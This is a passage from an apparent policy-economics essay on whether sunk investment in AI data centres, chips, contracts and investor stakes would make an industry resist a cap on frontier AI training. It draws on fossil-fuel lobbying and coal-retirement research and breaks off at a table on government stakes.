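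They then compared these estimates with federal lobbying records. Companies with more at stake spent more, whichever side they were on. Together they spent over $700 million, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, Rode's research institute at the University of Chicago. Finally, they used a game-theory model in which companies spend money to shift the bill's chances in their favour. In the model, the bill would have had a 55% chance of passing without any lobbying, and lobbying cut this by nearly a quarter, to 42%.

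The opponents won without outspending the other side. EPIC says the expected winners from the policy spent more than the expected losers, and Gabbatiss says the two sides spent comparable sums, but the expected losers' money had more effect. Meng and Rode suggest that the expected losers may have been better at organising, gathering information or lobbying on related issues, but lacked the data to find out which.

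The link between stakes and spending is a fairly convincing correlation in real data. The 13-point fall, however, depends on the model's assumptions about how lobbying works, because nobody can observe the same Congress without lobbyists. It also comes from a single, unusually contested bill.

Share prices are also a problem for the lock-in claim because they reflect all the profit investors expect, including profit from plants a company hasn't built yet. The companies that expected to lose included Boeing, Walmart and Ford as well as Marathon Oil. Meng and Rode therefore provide good evidence that companies defend expected profits, but they don't separate those profits from the value of existing assets.

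*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) found a much smaller effect. The study followed 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008, tracking individual provisions because Congress often moves them from one bill to another. A solar tax credit, for example, began in an energy bill that failed and became law as part of the bank bailout. On average, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by only 0.05 percentage points. A single group with no opponents would have had to spend at least $3 million to change that chance by 1.2 percentage points.

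Lobbying was still profitable, with average returns that Kang estimates at 137–152%. The average policy was worth over $500 million to the group concerned, so a 1.2-point change in probability was worth about $6 million. An industry can therefore have good reason to lobby even when lobbying rarely changes the outcome.

The findings of Kang and of Meng and Rode could both be right. Kang's average includes hundreds of provisions, 72% of which never got out of committee, while Meng and Rode studied Waxman-Markey, which attracted about 14% of all recorded lobbying spending at the time. A binding limit on frontier AI would probably be more like Waxman-Markey than like the average energy provision.

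### Which utilities fought climate laws

Comparing companies in the same industry better isolates the effect of what they own. *Electric utilities and American climate policy* (Kim, Urpelainen and Yang, 2015) linked lobbying reports on the climate bills of 2009–2010 to the fuels that each American electric utility used. Utilities that relied on gas or renewables expected to gain from the bills and were much more likely to lobby under their own names, seeking provisions that would benefit them. Utilities that relied on coal worked mainly through trade associations, which tried to stop the legislation.

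This supports the idea that a company's assets shape its politics. It doesn't prove it, because utilities with coal plants may also operate in states where politicians and voters favour coal for other reasons. Kim and colleagues used data on each state's politics and economy to allow for this, but such data can't capture every difference between states. Their results also show that counting only what companies spend in their own names can make an industry's opposition look weaker than it is.

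The pattern continued after Waxman-Markey failed. InfluenceMap's *Utilities Lobbying to Slow Energy Transition in United States* (2022) rated the 25 largest investor-owned utilities and found 11 obstructive, 10 mixed and only four broadly supportive of strong climate policy. It reports a correlation between obstructive utilities and weak state climate laws, but the influence could run either way, since weak laws give a utility less reason to change what it owns.

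Some useful evidence comes from renewable portfolio standards, laws that require utilities to get a growing share of their electricity from renewable sources. In an interview with Inside Climate News, *How Utility Companies and States Shaped America’s Clean Energy Transition* (2026), Joshua Basseches, who wrote a book on these laws, said he found that utilities were "key enablers" of renewable energy in some states, though he had expected them to behave like oil and gas companies. They acted more like fossil-fuel interests where they owned expensive power plants.

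Texas adopted its standard in 1999, despite a powerful fossil-fuel industry and a Republican legislature. The state was also splitting its utilities into separate companies for generating electricity, running the wires and selling power to customers. Basseches argues that breaking up these business interests made the standard possible. If he's right, who owns an industry's assets can matter as much as how much they're worth. An AI industry where the same companies own the data centres, develop the models and sell them may therefore resist limits more effectively than one where separate companies do each.

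### The rollback of state energy laws

In *Power politics*, Stokes (2015) compared six cases of change in state renewable energy laws, using archives and over 100 interviews to reconstruct who did what and in what order. She concluded that opponents were more likely to weaken an enacted law when they were more numerous, profitable or politically influential than its supporters, and that changes in public opinion or party control explained less.

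By then, Ohio and Arizona had weakened their laws, while Kansas and Colorado had fought off attempts to weaken theirs. But Kansas had also rolled back its law by the time Stokes published her book *Short Circuiting Policy* in 2020.

Breakthrough Institute's *Peering Through "The Fog of Enactment"* reviews Stokes's book. Stokes argues that when a legislature passes a new and technical law, even the people who wrote it often can't predict its effects, and calls this the "fog of enactment". Once the effects become clear, the groups that stand to lose organise against the law. Utilities and conservative groups learned from the first states to adopt renewable standards and organised against such standards in other states.

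In Ohio, utilities helped repeal a modest clean energy standard, which the state replaced with a bailout that benefited coal. Prosecutors later charged the Speaker of the Ohio House in a bribery scandal over the bailout (Columbia University, 2020).

Delaying a rule can be nearly as effective as repealing it. UC Santa Barbara's *Power Plays* cites one of Stokes's examples, a 1990 change to the Clean Air Act that called for limits on mercury. Utilities used legal battles to delay the new rules until 2011. A delay that long would span several generations of AI chips.

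Stokes's method follows decisions one by one, so it is good at showing how a particular law was weakened, but it can't show how often this happens. Hoffer's *Policy innovation and change* counted over 207 changes that state legislatures made to renewable standards and goals between 1995 and 2014. Most made small adjustments or raised the targets, and far fewer weakened them significantly.

The Breakthrough Institute also argues that Stokes divides the two sides too neatly. Some utilities set more ambitious clean energy targets than their states required, and others supported clean energy standards because the standards helped their struggling nuclear plants. This objection weakens the claim that utilities were united in opposition, but it fits the view that owners defend whatever assets they have.

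### Why coal declined anyway

Coal's rapid decline in Britain and the United States suggests that sunk investment alone cannot protect a technology. Britain got about 40% of its electricity from coal in 2012 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. In the United States, coal's share of electricity fell from about half in the mid-2000s to roughly a sixth by 2023.

The plants' age is part of the explanation. Davis and Socolow's data show that the United States and Europe expanded their power systems rapidly in the 1960s and 1970s. By the 2010s, many coal plants were at least 40 years old, and their owners had recovered most of what they'd paid. Keeping the plants open would also have required expensive repairs or pollution controls. The quasi-rent, as described in the earlier example, had therefore become small, and the owners had less to lose from closure.

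Coal also had a good substitute in natural gas. American companies had built many gas plants between 2000 and 2005, so when shale drilling made gas cheap, utilities could switch by running those plants more. Customers noticed no difference, and many of the utilities that closed coal plants earned money from the gas plants that replaced them. American regulators often let utilities recover the remaining cost of a closed plant from their customers, and Germany later paid owners of coal plants to close them.

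Policy played a larger part in Britain. European pollution rules pushed older plants towards closure, and from 2013 the government added its own carbon charge to the European one. Most of the country's coal mines had closed long before, so few miners remained to oppose the change. Erickson's estimates also suggest coal plants were easier to retire than their size and long lives would imply, because a carbon price of about $30 could be enough to close them.

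These explanations are compatible with lock-in, but they suggest that heavy past spending alone is not enough to cause it. Coal's falling share also overstates the move away from fossil fuels, because gas plants replaced much of the lost output and now have owners to defend them. Coal's decline was not global either. China alone accounted for 129 of the 307 Gt in Davis and Socolow's central estimate, mostly from plants built since the mid-1990s.

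Most AI data centres are new, so they resemble China's coal fleet more than Britain's. For their owners, the nearest equivalent of cheap gas is inference, which could make up for lost training revenue only if the price of inference held up.

Recent work suggests that owners' costs may no longer be the main obstacle to closing Europe's remaining fossil-fuel plants. In *Optimal Retirement of European Fossil Fuel Power Plants*, Rhoden (2026) modelled 850 of them. Every five years, each owner in the model uses the plant's age and the carbon price to decide whether to keep it running or close it for good. An owner may keep a plant open even when it loses money, because closing it gives up the chance to benefit if the carbon price later falls.

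For every fuel, closure became the better choice at carbon prices below recent European levels. Uncertainty about the future price raised this threshold by about a tenth, even when the expected price stayed the same. Similarly, owners of AI clusters who think the next government will repeal a limit could have a reason to keep their clusters ready and keep fighting the limit.

The cleanest plants closed first in the model. With Rhoden's inputs, a gas plant has about €14 left per megawatt-hour after fuel and fixed costs, and a lignite plant (which burns cheap, dirty brown coal) has about €66. Lignite emits roughly three times as much as gas, but its margin is so much wider that it takes a higher carbon price to make it unprofitable. A charge on an activity can therefore leave the most harmful form running longest if that form is also the most profitable.

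The model is exploratory and leaves out the payments owners get for keeping plants available and the high prices they can charge when power is scarce. Either could explain why plants that look unprofitable in the model stay open, so the results don't show that real owners are ignoring their own interests.

Political protection could also explain why old coal plants keep running even after their owners have little to lose from closing them. Inside Climate News reports that the Trump administration has acted to stop old American coal plants from closing, which officials say helps the grid.

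## How long chips, buildings and power plants keep their value

Within a few years, the owners of an AI campus have little to lose from closing much of it, whereas coal plants took decades to reach that point. About two-thirds of the cost of a campus is chips and other computing equipment, which companies usually write off within six years. The rest is land, buildings and electrical systems, which can last much longer. The strength of any lock-in therefore depends on which of these assets a limit would idle and how soon their owners would have replaced them anyway.

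### What a one-gigawatt campus costs

In October 2026, the research firm Bernstein published a detailed estimate of the cost of a campus that draws one gigawatt and uses Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks. 财联社's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises it. Each rack is a cabinet of 72 AI processors with their memory and network equipment, and a gigawatt can supply 3,557 racks. The first four rows of this table are Bernstein's costs per rack multiplied by 3,557.

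| Part of the campus | Cost in billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors | 14.1 | 36% |
| Memory and storage | 6.4 | 16% |
| Network equipment | 4.2 | 11% |
| Other parts of the racks | 2.1 | 5% |
| Land and buildings | 4.5 | 11% |
| Electrical systems | 3.2 | 8% |
| Cooling | 1.8 | 5% |
| Other mechanical and electrical equipment | 3.2 | 8% |
| Total | 39.5 | 100% |

Bernstein's total is between $34.6 billion and $39 billion with chips from AMD, Google or OpenAI, or with older Nvidia chips. These estimates go out of date quickly. Bernstein has cut its estimate for a Rubin rack from $9.1 million to $7.5 million, partly because it expects cheaper memory.

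Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses $38 billion per gigawatt drawn by the computing equipment alone. This is typically equivalent to $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole site, well below Bernstein's figure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives $50 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. He was launching a product that speeds up construction, so a high figure helped his case.

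Estimates of the total cost differ much more than estimates of each component's share. Bernstein and Epoch AI both put computing equipment at 68% of the cost, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by three Bank of Italy economists, puts it at 67%. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, with a total of $44 billion, had nearly the same split.

Power's share of the cost is harder to estimate. An older Bernstein breakdown in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* puts generators and turbines at about 6% of the total cost, transformers at 5%, and the batteries and other equipment that bridge short power cuts at 4%. But most of these estimates leave out the power station. Epoch AI and the Bank of Italy economists both assume that the campus buys all its electricity from the grid. A campus with its own gas plant would cost more, and a larger share of that cost would go to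 long-lived assets.

### The dispute over six years

Companies spread the price of a server over its expected useful life, usually in equal parts, and deduct one part from their profit each year. This yearly deduction is called depreciation. For the $26.8 billion of computing equipment in Bernstein's campus, it is $4.5 billion a year if the company expects the equipment to last six years, or $8.9 billion a year if it expects three.

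| Company | Accounting life of servers | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 6 years | |
| Microsoft | 2–6 years | |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised from 4 to 5, then to 5.5 in January 2025 |
| Amazon | 5 years | Cut from 6 |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | 6 years | |

Meta's latest extension of its servers' useful life reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. The Israeli news site CTech reports that Meta has also extended the useful life of some servers that don't run AI to seven years.

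Amazon moved in the opposite direction at about the same time. It also retired some servers and network equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. The investment newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet quotes Amazon's explanation that technology had begun to develop faster, particularly in AI. Amazon's decision is better evidence than Meta's because it lowered the company's profits. But it is weak evidence about AI chips, because the retired equipment may have been mostly ordinary servers.

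Some investors think that even five years is too long. In November 2025, Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the large technology companies of understating depreciation to raise their profits. INDmoney's *The $176 Billion AI Accounting Trick* reports his estimate that five of them would understate it by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from Brightman, an investment analyst, who thinks AI hardware lasts about three years, compared with the 40 to 45 years over which owners wrote off steel mills and railway tracks.

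In October 2026 Mark Zuckerberg told an interviewer that an H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing power was still scarce. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, takes this as a sign that owning data centres is more like being a landlord than holding perishable goods. Zuckerberg has an interest in making this claim, since Meta owns many of these chips and its profits depend on how long it says they last. He was also speaking during a shortage, and old chips will probably lose value quickly if the supply of new ones catches up with demand.

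Chips can also break. The Bank of Italy economists say extreme heat could raise failure rates, but give no figures. They add that manufacturers' warranties usually cover failures and that newer racks can work around a failed component. Chips therefore seem more likely to be retired early because they are obsolete than because they have worn out, although companies publish too little about failures to be sure.

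Brightman and Zuckerberg could both be right, because they are describing different things. By Brightman's test, a chip's useful life ends when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of its purchase price. But an owner deciding whether to fight a limit cares only about the quasi-rent, which is the revenue left after running costs. Those costs are fairly low, so a chip can fail Brightman's test and still earn its owner money for years. Even at a high electricity price, Bernstein puts a campus's power bill at $1.3 billion a year, compared with $6.6 billion in depreciation if the owner spreads the cost of the whole campus over six years.

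Electricity is scarce, so an owner may scrap a working chip because a newer one would earn more from the same power. The old chip then has little quasi-rent left, but the power connection has a lot.

### What happens when the buying stops

Suppose a company spends $100 on chips every year and writes off each batch in equal parts over five years. Just after its latest purchase, the newest batch is on its books at $100, and the older ones at $80, $60, $40 and $20. The total is $300, or 60% of the $500 it spent on those five batches.

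Now suppose its purchases have doubled every year and just reached 100. The earlier batches cost 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so it has spent about 194 in five years. About 161 of that, or 83%, is still on the books because most of the chips are nearly new.

| Value still on the books | Buying 100 a year | Buying doubles each year to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the latest purchase | 300 | 161 |
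| One year after that, with no new purchases | 200 | 123 |
| Two years | 120 | 85 |
| Three years | 60 | 50 |
| Four years | 20 | 20 |
| Five years | 0 | 0 |

The large builders are somewhere between the two columns, since their spending has nearly tripled in two years. The share of their spending that they could still lose is about as high as it will ever be. But they will keep that much at stake in chips only if they keep buying them. If a company stopped buying today, the stake its existing chips give it in avoiding a limit would mostly disappear within three or four years, even if no one compensated the company or defeated it politically.

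The dispute over chips' useful lives matters less during a fast buildout, because most of the equipment is still new. If chips last three years instead of five, the share still on the books falls from 60% to 40% with steady buying, but only from 83% to 73% when purchases double each year. The shorter life has a larger effect after the buildout, when the exposure would disappear two years sooner.

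Companies have to spend a lot just to replace the equipment and buildings they use up. Depreciation is a rough measure of this replacement cost, and analysts' forecasts cited by CTech suggest that it could exceed $430 billion a year at four large technology companies within five years. The total capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2025 was about the same.

Microsoft put about 75% of its capital spending into short-lived assets such as processors in the quarter to September 2026, up from about 66% in the three quarters before and 50% a year earlier, according to a report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. If other companies have done the same, the newest part of the buildout will lose its value fastest. But one company's quarterly figures can reflect when leases start and deliveries arrive as much as a change in strategy.

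### Buildings and power last longer

In 2026 Microsoft raised the accounting life of its offices and data centres from 15 years to 25. It justified the change by how long it has used its buildings and expects to use them, but *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет*, an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews, also calls it a convenient accounting step. The article cites a 2024 study by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research body, which found that data centres typically last 10 to 15 years, and 11.3 on average.

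A building can stay sound long after its cooling and wiring stop being useful. Bernstein estimates that a Rubin rack draws about 220 kilowatts, while one of Google's current systems draws about 80. An operator who wants the densest new racks may have to replace the cooling and power distribution in a building that is only a few years old. *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI* (2025) argues that the traditional practice of replacing hardware on a regular cycle suits AI poorly, partly because new hardware costs more and requires more from the site around it.

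Even so, the difference from chips is large. Bernstein's campus has $12.7 billion in land, buildings and fixed equipment. If the owner writes all of it off over 15 years, $8.5 billion is left after five years. Over 25 years, $10.2 billion is left. The chips will be down to zero by then. (This treats land like everything else for simplicity, although land doesn't wear out.)

A gas plant built for the campus would have lost even less value. If it were depreciated over the 40-year life that Davis and Socolow used for power plants, seven-eighths of its cost would still be on the books.

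These long-lived assets can give their owners a financial interest in AI even after the first chips installed are worthless. An empty data centre earns nothing, so its owner has a reason to want another generation of chips. Each new generation adds another investment to protect, perhaps twice as large as the investment in the building. But the owner can also earn rent from tenants who don't train frontier models.

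### How much of a campus only frontier training can use

Companies often train their newest models on the newest chips and move older chips to lighter work such as inference. The Bank of Italy economists expect this to keep chips earning money well after better ones become available. Feeley also points out that a company that owns its chips can rent the capacity to someone else, which a company renting from a cloud provider can't do.

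Some chips, such as those in OpenAI's Jalapeno system, are optimised for inference and can't easily be used for training. A cap on training would hardly affect the owner of a campus full of these chips, except by delaying better models.

The equipment most specific to frontier training is probably the network that joins separate racks into one large machine, because inference usually needs far fewer chips to work together on a single task. Bernstein estimates that this network costs about $500,000 per Rubin rack, or $1.8 billion for the campus. That is under 5% of the campus's total cost, and even this equipment has some use in inference. So at least nine-tenths of a campus, by cost, could do other work under a limit that covered only training.

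The other work might not pay as well. Zuckerberg says that if AI succeeds, "plenty of other people want all our compute". That is more likely to be true when one company changes its plans than when a limit pushes every training cluster into inference at once. The present shortage of compute would soften the fall in prices, but nobody knows by how much.

Land, buildings and power connections are even less specific to AI training than chips are. A data centre can house any chips, and a site with a large power supply is valuable because large power supplies are hard to get. The building is still specific to computing, because converting it to another use would waste most of its cooling and electrical equipment.

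Power plants and transmission lines can serve homes, factories and other data centres if they are connected to the grid. Epoch AI finds that campuses with their own generators almost always connect to the grid eventually. The main exceptions would be plants that never get a connection and plants in regions with surplus power. Someone other than the AI company may then have to pay for a plant with too few customers.

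### Applying the measures from fossil-fuel research

We can use Erickson's measures to compare these assets if we replace emissions with the computing or power that an asset could still supply. Over-commitment is then the part of that supply that a limit would prohibit. The cost of early retirement is the payment that would fully compensate an owner for idling the asset.

| | Chips and other computing equipment | Buildings and fixed equipment | Power plants and grid lines |
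|---|---|---|---|
| Life | About 3–6 years | About 11–25 years | Decades |
| Over-commitment if a limit covers only training | Small, because the chips can run existing models | Small | Very small |
| Over-commitment if it also covers inference | Almost everything the chips could still do | Large, unless other computing fills the space | Small where other customers want the power |
| Cost of early retirement | Very high at first, then falls quickly | Moderate, falls slowly | Low where other customers want the power |

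The cost of idling chips is the least certain of these, but it has a lower bound. Epoch AI assumes that servers and network equipment have to earn 24% of their price each year to repay their cost with a normal return, and that buildings have to earn 13%. At its prices of $26 billion for the equipment and $12 billion for the buildings, that comes to about $7.8 billion a year for a one-gigawatt campus, 80% of it for the equipment. A campus that only breaks even would therefore lose roughly that much for each year it stands idle, and a profitable one would lose more. Huang says a campus can bring in $40 billion a year in revenue, which would put the loss far higher, although part of that revenue would pay for electricity, staff and model development.

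Chips therefore resemble cars in Erickson's results more than coal plants, because they are short-lived but very expensive to scrap early. As with cars, a government could exempt existing clusters and apply a limit only to new ones. Few exempt chips would remain after five years. The exemption would be a poor choice if existing clusters were already dangerous, and companies could rush to buy chips before the limit took effect.

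Erickson's fourth measure, institutional entrenchment, can't be applied to AI without two sets of market-share forecasts, one with a limit on frontier training and one without, and nobody seems to have published them.

### Shallow lock-in, or an industry that can't afford to stop

People can draw opposite conclusions from the short lives of chips.

Short chip lifetimes can be read as weakening lock-in, because owners never have more than a few years of chip value to defend. A limit announced far enough ahead would cost them little of what they had already spent. Companies could adjust by replacing fewer chips as the old ones aged, which would cut their exposure faster than any coal company could have in 2005.

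A limit could even benefit people who already own chips. Chips lose value mainly because better ones arrive. If a limit slowed both training and purchases of new chips, existing chips would stay competitive for longer, and their owners might earn more from them than planned. This assumes that the limit does not reduce demand for inference. Only companies that already have a large stock of chips would benefit, and companies that had planned to catch up would object.

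Constant replacement and quick payback could instead make the industry more sensitive to interruption. The Bank of Italy economists compare the full cost of one rack and its share of a building, about $4.5 million, with the rent cloud companies charged for such a rack in October 2025, which was $6.6–10.1 million a year. Running the rack costs about $0.2 million a year. They conclude that a new data centre pays for itself in about a year. On Huang's figures, payback takes about 15 months before running costs.

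These calculations probably overstate the industry's earnings, because they use list prices, although large customers negotiate discounts, and assume that the racks are almost always busy. But if they are even roughly right, a new chip earns a large part of its lifetime income in its first year or two, and a halt in that period is very expensive. Huang told his audience that a three-month delay postpones about $10 billion in revenue, a fifth of the price he gave for the whole campus. For a campus that only breaks even, the Epoch AI figures imply a loss of about $2 billion over the same three months.

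How much income a company permanently loses by pausing depends on what its competitors do. If one company idles its chips for six months while others keep buying better ones, it returns to the market with older equipment and fewer customers. If everyone stops, including the chip makers, much of the income may be delayed rather than lost. Lost income is therefore a stronger objection to a limit in one country than to one that binds all the main builders.

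Quick payback also affects lenders and owners differently. Once a campus has earned back its price, its owner can repay the loans, and the lenders then have no further reason to care about a limit. The owner still does, because even an old chip that has paid for itself can be worth defending from a limit as long as it earns more than it costs to run.

I think the first reading fits a cap on training better. Almost all the equipment could keep working, so the money already invested would be fairly safe, and companies would mainly lose future profit from models they hadn't built. The second reading fits a halt that also covers inference, which would cut off revenue immediately.

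Suppliers have different reasons to worry about a cap than the companies that own the chips. Nvidia earns most of its money from a chip when it sells it. If a cap led companies to keep their old chips for two more years, they could still earn money from them, but Nvidia would lose sales immediately, as would memory makers and the firms that assemble racks. These suppliers could be the strongest opponents of a limit on new clusters, even one that let every existing data centre keep running.

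## Lenders, shareholders and governments with money in AI infrastructure

The large builders can't easily reduce their stake in AI chips by ceasing to buy them, because they have signed contracts for equipment and electricity years ahead. They have also borrowed from bondholders, guaranteed other companies' rent and sold shares to the public, and several governments have invested alongside them. All of these groups could lose money under a limit on frontier AI, though how much depends on each contract's terms.

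### What companies have agreed to buy

A purchase commitment is a contract to pay later for something the supplier hasn't delivered. It stays off the balance sheet until delivery, so companies disclose it separately. The table shows figures in billions of dollars for the end of September 2026, which *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) takes from company filings.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet started | Total |
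|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 924.4 | 130.5 | 1,054.9 |
| Meta | 454.5 | 355.7 | 810.2 |
| Amazon | 254.4 | 164.9 | 419.3 |

Microsoft's filing gives no total. UDN's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* puts Alphabet's total slightly higher, at $1.08 trillion, because it adds other obligations to the leases. Alphabet's purchase commitments were $811 billion at the end of June, according to *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026). If both figures count the same things, the commitments grew by $113 billion in three months.

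The three companies' totals can't be added or ranked, because each company counts differently. Where a price or quantity can change, Alphabet counts the most it might have to pay and Amazon counts the least. Alphabet includes open purchase orders, while Amazon leaves out orders it can generally cancel. The totals also include items that have little to do with AI, such as Alphabet's content licences and Meta's virtual-reality hardware.

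Much of the committed spending also falls due fairly late. Alphabet has to pay $213.4 billion within a year, but some of its energy contracts last until 2054. Meta has to pay 37% of its commitments by the end of 2027 and the rest later.

A company may be able to get out of a contract for less than the full price. Let P be the price it has agreed to pay, V what the goods would be worth to it under a limit, and F the fee for cancelling. If V is below P, then:

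loss = the smaller of F and P − V

Suppose a company has agreed to buy $10 billion of chips next year, and a cap on training would reduce their value to the company to $7 billion, for use in inference. The company loses $3 billion if it takes the chips. If it can cancel for $2 billion, it will, and the chip maker has to find another buyer. So the cheaper contracts are to cancel, the more of the loss falls on suppliers. Clauses that release a company when a new law makes a contract illegal probably wouldn't help it much, because a cap on training doesn't make buying chips illegal.

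Anthropic's contract to rent computing from SpaceX shows how much exit terms matter. It costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total. But InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* notes that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is bound to pay only about $3.75 billion.

Anthropic probably can't leave all of its contracts this easily. It has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments (The Korea Times, 2026, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). At that rate, the commitments would take about 20 years of revenue to pay. Revenue was 13 times higher than a year earlier, so Anthropic is clearly counting on further growth. A training cap that slowed this growth could leave it unable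 to pay, even if it kept every current customer.

Commitments also overlap. When Anthropic promises to rent computing from Google, Google has a reason to order more chips from Broadcom, which orders them from the manufacturer TSMC. Adding up everyone's contracts would exaggerate the money at stake, because the same dollar can be counted at each step. The contracts would still show fairly well how many companies a drop in demand could affect.

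### Lenders and guarantors

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Italian news site LaC News24. In the third quarter, Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, while its capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion (IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown*).

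A limit on frontier AI would put these bondholders at less risk than the amounts they have lent might suggest. Alphabet's bonds are unsecured, so no particular building or batch of chips backs them, and Alphabet can repay them with money from search advertising as well as AI. A lender to a single campus with one tenant is much more exposed.

Companies often finance a data center campus through a separate company that borrows the money, owns the buildings and rents them out. This can keep most of the debt off the tenant's balance sheet. Meta did this for its Louisiana campus in October 2025 with the investment firm Blue Owl, which took 80% of the venture. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, but Meta promised to pay investors, up to a fixed maximum, if it leaves and the campus has lost value. A limit on frontier AI would therefore concern these investors mainly if it led Meta to leave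 and the loss exceeded that maximum.

Alphabet has given even larger guarantees. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $98.5 billion of them in its filing. *Alphabet alerta sobre riesgos de la IA mientras aumentan sus compromisos financieros*, in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, reports that this is about $23 billion more than a quarter earlier. If certain data-centre tenants stop paying rent, Alphabet has to pay it. Alphabet also backs $16.2 billion in energy-related obligations, some until 2049, and may have to buy back up to $6.6 billion of AI chip systems from customers.

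Some of this supports Alphabet's own sales. The company owns a minority stake in Crux AI, a venture with the investment firm Blackstone, and has promised up to $10 billion in guarantees for it. Crux has signed a $16.8 billion contract with Google Cloud. The contract accounted for over a third of the quarter's growth in Google Cloud's order backlog.

A guarantee moves risk from the lender to the guarantor. Alphabet's guarantees, which total $98.5 billion, therefore give lenders less reason to oppose a limit and Alphabet more, which could concentrate political opposition. If each tenant had a 5% chance of failing, Alphabet could expect to pay about 5% of that total, or $5 billion. In ordinary times tenants would mostly fail separately, but a halt that covered inference could make many fail together and cost Alphabet most of the $98.5 billion. A cap on training alone would be far less dangerous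 to Alphabet.

The lenders' stake may also shrink. UDN reports that Oracle expects its capital spending to fall in its 2029 fiscal year, when it plans to pay for growth without outside funding. That depends on revenue arriving as planned.

### Suppliers that own their customers' shares

Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic and agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion more, with most of that depending on Anthropic meeting certain milestones. Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. When a supplier finances a customer this way, a limit on frontier AI could reduce both the supplier's sales and the value of its stake in the customer.

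When Anthropic went public in November 2026, seven suppliers and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of its shares: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. Several of them also supply Anthropic's competitors, so they would lose more from a limit on the whole industry than from Anthropic falling behind.

Alphabet's private investments are large enough to affect its profits. El Espectador reports that these investments, mainly a holding that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, gained $77.4 billion in value in the second quarter of 2026 and $3 billion in the third, when Alphabet's entire net income was $26.2 billion. Gains on paper can disappear quickly, but a board will still notice a rule that threatens them.

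Nvidia depends more on sales than on its investments, so selling its shares in Anthropic would do little to reduce its financial interest in frontier training. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, an article on the German investment site AktienCheck, reports that Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in a single quarter, including $60.1 billion to hyperscalers.

### Savers and the stock market

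Anthropic was the first frontier developer to list its shares. Its initial public offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)), with up to 20% of the shares set aside for individual investors (Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, even though US stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

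OpenAI has had more trouble raising money. In June, a report that it might delay its listing to 2027 lowered the share prices of banks and of SoftBank, one of its largest investors (Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). By December, it had postponed the listing to the first half of 2027. It had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, after investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026)).

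Many people own AI shares without choosing to, because their pension invests in a fund that tracks a share index. The AI Now Institute says seven technology companies make up 30% of the S&P 500, so a saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracks that index has $30,000 in those companies. If a limit on frontier AI cut the companies' value by a fifth, the saver would lose $6,000. She probably wouldn't campaign against the limit, but tens of millions of savers with similar losses would worry any government. Index funds therefore add more to the industry's structural power than to its organised support.

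Shareholders don't necessarily want the buildout to continue at its current speed, as the fall in Alphabet's shares in October suggests. Those who think the companies are spending too much might welcome a limit that let every company skip the next round of building. An investor who owns the whole index would gain less, because lower spending by Alphabet also means lower sales for Nvidia.

Anthropic's listing could help researchers measure some of this. If a government seriously proposed a limit on frontier AI, researchers could repeat Meng and Rode's comparison of share prices with betting markets. If Anthropic's shares fell much more than those of companies that own data centres, investors would probably be more worried about losing future models than about idle equipment.

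Anthropic's behaviour does not fit the lock-in claim well. Two months before the company's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. On the day of the listing, he promised to pace training and said the company "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He and six co-founders own shares worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so they have a great deal to lose if growth slows.

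Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose against profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that this would make some investors value the shares less. But a promise to slow down, fairly easy to make on the day of a successful listing, would be much harder to keep if Anthropic needed the income from a new model to pay for its commitments.

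### What governments have at stake

A government can be involved in AI infrastructure in several ways, and a limit would affect each differently.

| Role | Example | What a cap on frontier training might cost the government |
|---|---|---|
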